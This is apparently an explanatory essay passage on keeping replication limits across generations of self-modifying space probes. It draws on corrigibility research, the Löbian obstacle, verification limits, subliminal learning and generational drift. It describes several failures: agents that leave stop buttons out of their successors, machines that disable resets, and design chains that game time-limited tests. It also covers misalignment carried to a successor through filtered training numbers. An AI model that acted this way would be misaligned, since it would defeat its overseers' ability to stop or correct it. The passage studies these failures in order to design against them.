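The argument protects a replication limit only if the limit is one of the machine's goals. Suppose the probe is choosing between two designs for its successor. The first starts a line that will survey 1,000 stars and never exceed 100 machines. The second has no limiter, and its line will survey 50,000 stars and grow to 5,000 machines. If the probe values only surveys, at one point per star, it will build the second. If it also subtracts 20 points for each machine above 100, the second design scores 50,000 − 4,900 × 20 = −48,000, and it will build the first. A lock on the probe's own builder doesn't change this comparison, because it restricts what the probe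 can do now but gives it no reason to fit a lock to its successor.

The machine must also judge the future by the goals it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the ability to modify oneself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of its changes and scores them with its current utility function. A probe that scored each future by the goals it would have by then could replace "survey the stars" with a goal it had already met, and count this as a success. It could also replace a cap of 100 with a cap of a billion and never break it. "Harmless" here means only that the goals survive, so the result doesn't protect against goals that the designers chose badly.

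### A stop button that the builder does not value

Designers might prefer a machine that is indifferent to its limiter, since it would have no motive to fight the limiter. But Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, found that such a machine may leave the limiter out of whatever it builds. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. One of their requirements is that the agent build only successors that also obey shutdown commands.

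Their model has three steps. The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. A utility function U_N scores its normal work, and another, U_S, rewards it for shutting down properly after a press. If U_S pays too little, the agent gains by preventing a press, and if it pays too much, the agent gains by causing one. To remove both motives, Soares and colleagues examined a correction based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. For each first action a, it adds to U_S the amount

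f(a) = E[U_N if nobody presses] − E[U_S if somebody presses]

where E is the expected value after action a. The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button.

Suppose the probe can build a successor with or without a stop mechanism, and leaving the mechanism out saves enough time for one more survey. U_S deducts a million points for an unstoppable successor.

| Successor | Total if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | Correction f | Total if somebody presses |
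|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stop mechanism | 999 | 0 | 999 | 999 |
| Without | 1,000 | −1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The correction grows to cancel the penalty exactly, so the probe leaves out the mechanism for the sake of one survey. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the gain or how large the penalty. In their example, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site would accept no inconvenience to make the machines halt when someone presses the button. The agent itself still shuts down as intended, so testing the agent alone would not reveal the problem.

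They also considered adding a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons, but thought the agent would then search for successors that the penalty's wording did not cover. They could not tell the agent to preserve the button at any cost either, because it might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that the button worked. They found no design that met all their requirements.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder correction that compensates the machine only once it reaches the point where someone could press the button. The machine can then gain by never reaching that point, for instance by turning itself into a machine with no button. In one example, a slight disadvantage to doing so was enough to deter it, but this depended on the numbers chosen.

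A later design, described in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), looks better on this point because it encodes the shutdown behaviour in the reward function. The agent has an incentive to protect that function, so its successors inherit the behaviour along with the goals. The proof depends on several conditions, including physical safeguards in how people build the agent, and the paper warns that the formal requirements sometimes cover less than one would like. The design suggests that a replication limit should be part of what the machine protects, so that goal preservation can pass it on to successors. If the limit is a separate feature that the machine has no incentive to keep, any attempt to save weight or time could remove it.

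### The Löbian obstacle

Even a probe that values its limit has to work out whether a successor will respect it. If the successor is more intelligent, the probe cannot predict each of its decisions, because doing so would require equal intelligence. The probe therefore needs a general reason to trust the successor's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which approve others in turn, like identical tiles repeating across a floor. They found that the most obvious design for such agents fails.

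Suppose that each machine acts only after proving in a formal system T that the act is safe. T is a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The first machine does not know what its successor will do, but it does know that the successor will act only on proofs in T. To approve the successor, the first machine would try to prove that whatever T proves is true, but it would have to do so in T itself.

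The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why this cannot work. Let φ be any claim, and suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". One can construct a sentence ψ that means "if T proves ψ, then φ". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose T proves ψ. T can then also prove that it proves ψ.
2. From these two facts, T can prove φ.
3. By the starting assumption, φ is therefore true.
4. So if T proves ψ, then φ. This is ψ itself, and T can carry out the whole argument, so T proves ψ.
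5. By steps 1 and 2, T therefore proves φ.

If T can prove that any claim it proves is true, then it can prove every claim, including false ones. For example, it could prove that building a million extra copies stays within a cap of 100. A consistent system therefore cannot prove itself sound. If the first machine requires such a proof before approving a successor, it cannot approve one that reasons as it does, even an exact copy.

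The machine can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each later system Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ with the added axiom that everything Tₖ proves is true. A machine with T₃ can prove T₂ sound and build a successor that uses it. That successor can build one with T₁, which can build one with T₀. The chain ends there because the sequence has no weaker system. Starting with T₂₄ would allow 24 generations. This is an unintended generation limit, much like Ellery's tail. But a machine whose goals call for more successors would have a strong reason to stop requiring proofs.

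Hein and Baxter mention a result by the logician John Myhill that seems to contradict this. He proved that a sequence of machines can exist in which each builds another that can prove more theorems than it can. The two results are compatible because a machine with T₃ can mechanically write down the next axiom and install T₄ in its offspring, even though it cannot prove from T₃ that the new axiom is true.

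### Replies to the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions in which an endless sequence of agents can each justify the next without their proving power falling below a set level. Agents with this kind of trust can run into another problem, the procrastination paradox. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that agents that trust their future selves without a reason tend to be consistent, but may put off a task forever because they can always do it later. For example, a probe with a jammed counter might trust its successor to fix the counter or to make sure that a later machine does. If every successor reasons the same way, no machine ever fixes the counter.

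*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a direct reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, proposes letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean being allowed to rewrite only some parts of its code. A Philosopher probe could then improve its science programs freely, while an unchanged older program decided whether the builder may run. This arrangement seems good for a single machine, but it is harder to maintain in a successor with a different body, because the older program has to control a builder that its programmers never saw.

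The problem also extends beyond machines that search for mathematical proofs. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy are based on one of the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent in the same way once an agent can reason about its own reasoning. The paper offers two alternative logics that avoid the inconsistency.

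Another option is to give up certainty. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so a machine might be able to think, without contradiction, that its successor's conclusions are probably right. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport try to turn this into a positive result for agents that maximise expected utility using updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

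Demski and colleagues have two main theorems so far, which they call sketches. In the first, an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its success depends only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. In the second, the agent chooses one action at a time, and the result also requires that its separate choices never get stuck in a combination worse than another it could have reached. The researchers acknowledge that the first theorem leaves no real decision for a later self to make, and that the second comes close to assuming the trust it is supposed to explain.

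The first condition is a particular problem for a limiter. A ten-kilogram reserve limiter slows a probe down even if it never changes a decision, so a probe without it would make the same decisions and do better. The theorems also don't rule out changes that the agent is indifferent to, and the stop button shows how much damage an indifferent agent can do.

### What a general test cannot do

The Löbian obstacle arises when a machine wants to trust everything its successor might later conclude. It could ask for something narrower, such as a proof that, whatever the successor thinks, its control program never starts the builder once the count has reached zero.

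No automatic test can determine, for every possible program, whether a machine running it will exceed its replication limit. For any program P, one could design a machine that first runs P, then copies itself without limit if P finishes. A test that could always determine whether a machine will exceed its limit could therefore also determine whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such test exists. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs have or all lack. A computer with a fixed memory is technically exempt because it has a finite number of states. But a million bits of memory have 2^1,000,000 states, too many to check one by one, and a replicator can build more memory.

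Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this reasoning to an automatic gate that approves or rejects redesigns. They construct a design that contains the gate and runs it on the design's own description. The design then acts as an improvement if the gate rejects it and as a failure if the gate approves it. No gate can therefore approve all the improvements and nothing else, and adding random choices to the gate does not help. They acknowledge that this is close to restating Rice's theorem. They add that no gate can be guaranteed to pick a good design from every list of proposals that contains one.

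These results allow a gate that never approves a bad design, as long as it rejects some good ones. Rejecting good designs matters less for a replication limit than for most uses of self-improvement, because the probe only replicates more slowly. The practical approach is therefore to reject any design that comes without a proof that it keeps the limit, and to make designs that are easy to prove things about. In one version, called proof-carrying code, whoever writes a program supplies a proof that it obeys a rule, and the recipient needs only a small, simple program to check the proof.

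In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, does what its specification requires. The work took roughly 20 person-years. A program that controls access to a replicator's builder might be that small, though the replicator's software as a whole would not be. A proof of it would cover only the program and would assume that the hardware works as described, so a successor could still physically bypass the controller.

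A gate can instead run each design in simulation for a limited time. Moser and colleagues show that this works for a finite list of proposals, but the guarantee applies only to behaviour within the time limit. They also construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the score on the limited test and lowers the true score. For example, if the test covered ten simulated years, each design could look more restrained than the last during those years but copy itself faster from the eleventh year on.

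### Successors trained on their parents' output

Proofs are least useful when the successor is a large neural network, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand. A parent machine might train such a successor on its own output. Researchers would then have to test by experiment whether the parent's restraint passes to its offspring, and recent work on language models gives a partial answer.

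In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and about 60 per cent afterwards. The researchers also took a model that had become malicious after training on insecure computer code and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists it wrote. A model trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions more often than models trained on ordinary lists.

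The effect mostly disappeared when parent and offspring came from different base models. The researchers offered a mathematical explanation, which is that if two networks start with the same weights, training one a small step on the other's output tends to pull it towards the other, whatever the output is about. Later that year, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress the effect.

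For a replicator, this means that an offspring with its parent's starting weights could inherit a loss of restraint from training data that looks harmless to an inspector. Restraint might pass on in the same way. But a Philosopher probe that gave its successor a new kind of network could not rely on this inheritance, so restraint would be least secure where the redesign was largest. The evidence is indirect because the experiments mostly covered a single generation and simple traits, and none tested whether a model that limits its own copying produces offspring that also limit theirs.

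Rarely used behaviour may be especially easy to lose. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text written by the one before, and found that unusual content disappeared first. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in every round greatly reduced the damage. A limiter that acts once in a machine's lifetime would rarely appear in the machine's ordinary output, so a builder would have to add examples of it.

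### Drift over many generations

Even a small chance of losing the limit at each redesign adds up over generations. Suppose that chance is 1 per cent, independent of the other redesigns, and that a line never regains the limit once lost. The chance that a single line still has the limit after n generations is 0.99^n.

| Generations | Chance that the line keeps the limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 0.79 |
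| 69 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.37 |

A branching family loses the limit sooner. With two offspring per machine per round, three rounds produce 26 new machines, and the chance that all of them keep the limit is 0.99^26, or 0.77. After Ellery's 24 rounds, about 42 billion of the 282 billion machines (15 per cent) would have lost it, even if the ones without a limit made no extra copies.

The risk per redesign would have to be about 3.5 × 10^-14 for a 99 per cent chance of no loss anywhere in that population. Error-correcting codes can make random copying errors that rare, but nobody could directly measure a risk that low for redesigns. Showing at 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 1 per cent takes about 300 test redesigns with no failures, and showing that it is below 3.5 × 10^-14 would take more than 80 trillion.

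A limit can also loosen gradually. Suppose each machine accepts a successor whose population cap is up to 2 per cent higher than its own, because the difference seems negligible. A cap of 100 could rise to 161 after 24 generations and 724 after 100. If every machine instead compared its successor with the original design, the cap could never exceed 102. The comparison is very easy when the limit is a number, but much harder when the limit is a disposition in a neural network, or when "one machine" no longer means what it meant to the original designers.

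### Fixed weights, resets and outside approval

The simplest remedy is to stop the machine from learning by fixing the weights of its neural networks, as Ellery and Eiben propose. Since printed circuits vary, a designer could perhaps let each new machine calibrate briefly within narrow bounds and then lock the weights. Fixed weights would prevent drift within a machine's lifetime, but a machine whose fixed networks were already good enough at design could still design a successor with different weights. Fixed weights suit an Explorer, which needs no new designs, much better than a Philosopher.

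Another approach is to let machines learn but regularly return them to a saved state that people have examined. In 2010, Carl Shulman discussed this for whole brain emulations, which would be software copies of human minds. He argued that an organisation could run many copies of one trusted emulation and restore them to the saved version before their values had time to change. Copies that shared the organisation's aims might agree to this.

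Suppose a machine has a 0.1 per cent chance per day of losing its restraint. Over ten years without a reset, the chance of this happening is about 97 per cent. With a reset every ten days, the machine would probably still lose its restraint three or four times in ten years, but for less than ten days each time. A factory that takes six months to build another could not finish an escape in that time. Loading the saved state into each offspring, instead of the parent's current state, would also keep drift from passing to the next generation.

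Resets have two serious weaknesses. First, a machine that has drifted may expect the next reset and disable it. The reset therefore has to run on hardware the machine cannot alter, but a machine with a factory can alter most hardware. Second, the saved state fits only the body it was tested on. A Philosopher that redesigns its computer has to translate the state, and someone must check the translation because it is itself a redesign. A reset also erases what the probe has learned about its surroundings, unless the probe can store that knowledge separately from its goals.

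Outside approval means that someone other than the builder does the checking. Ellery and Eiben describe EvoSphere, Eiben's earlier proposal for evolving robots. The robots' descriptions can mix and vary freely, but a single production centre builds all the bodies. Human operators can shut the centre down, which stops all further reproduction but leaves existing robots running. New robots go through a nursery where they learn to control their bodies, and only those that then perform their task properly may replicate.

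Ellery and Eiben rejected full centralisation for the Moon. A compromise would let factories copy an approved design freely but reserve new designs for the central plant. This would work only if the factories could build nothing except the approved design, which means giving up von Neumann's universal constructor. If a proposed successor were more intelligent than the approvers, they would also face the same difficulty as the first machine in the Löbian argument. They could still reject every design that lacked a small, provable controller.

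Distance weakens this remedy too. Hein and Baxter suggest that people at home could send improved AI to a probe by radio, so in principle they could do all the redesigning themselves. But a probe 100 light years away would have to describe the local materials and then wait 200 years for a design. Its makers would have to give it a strong enough preference for waiting, and every successor would have to keep that preference.
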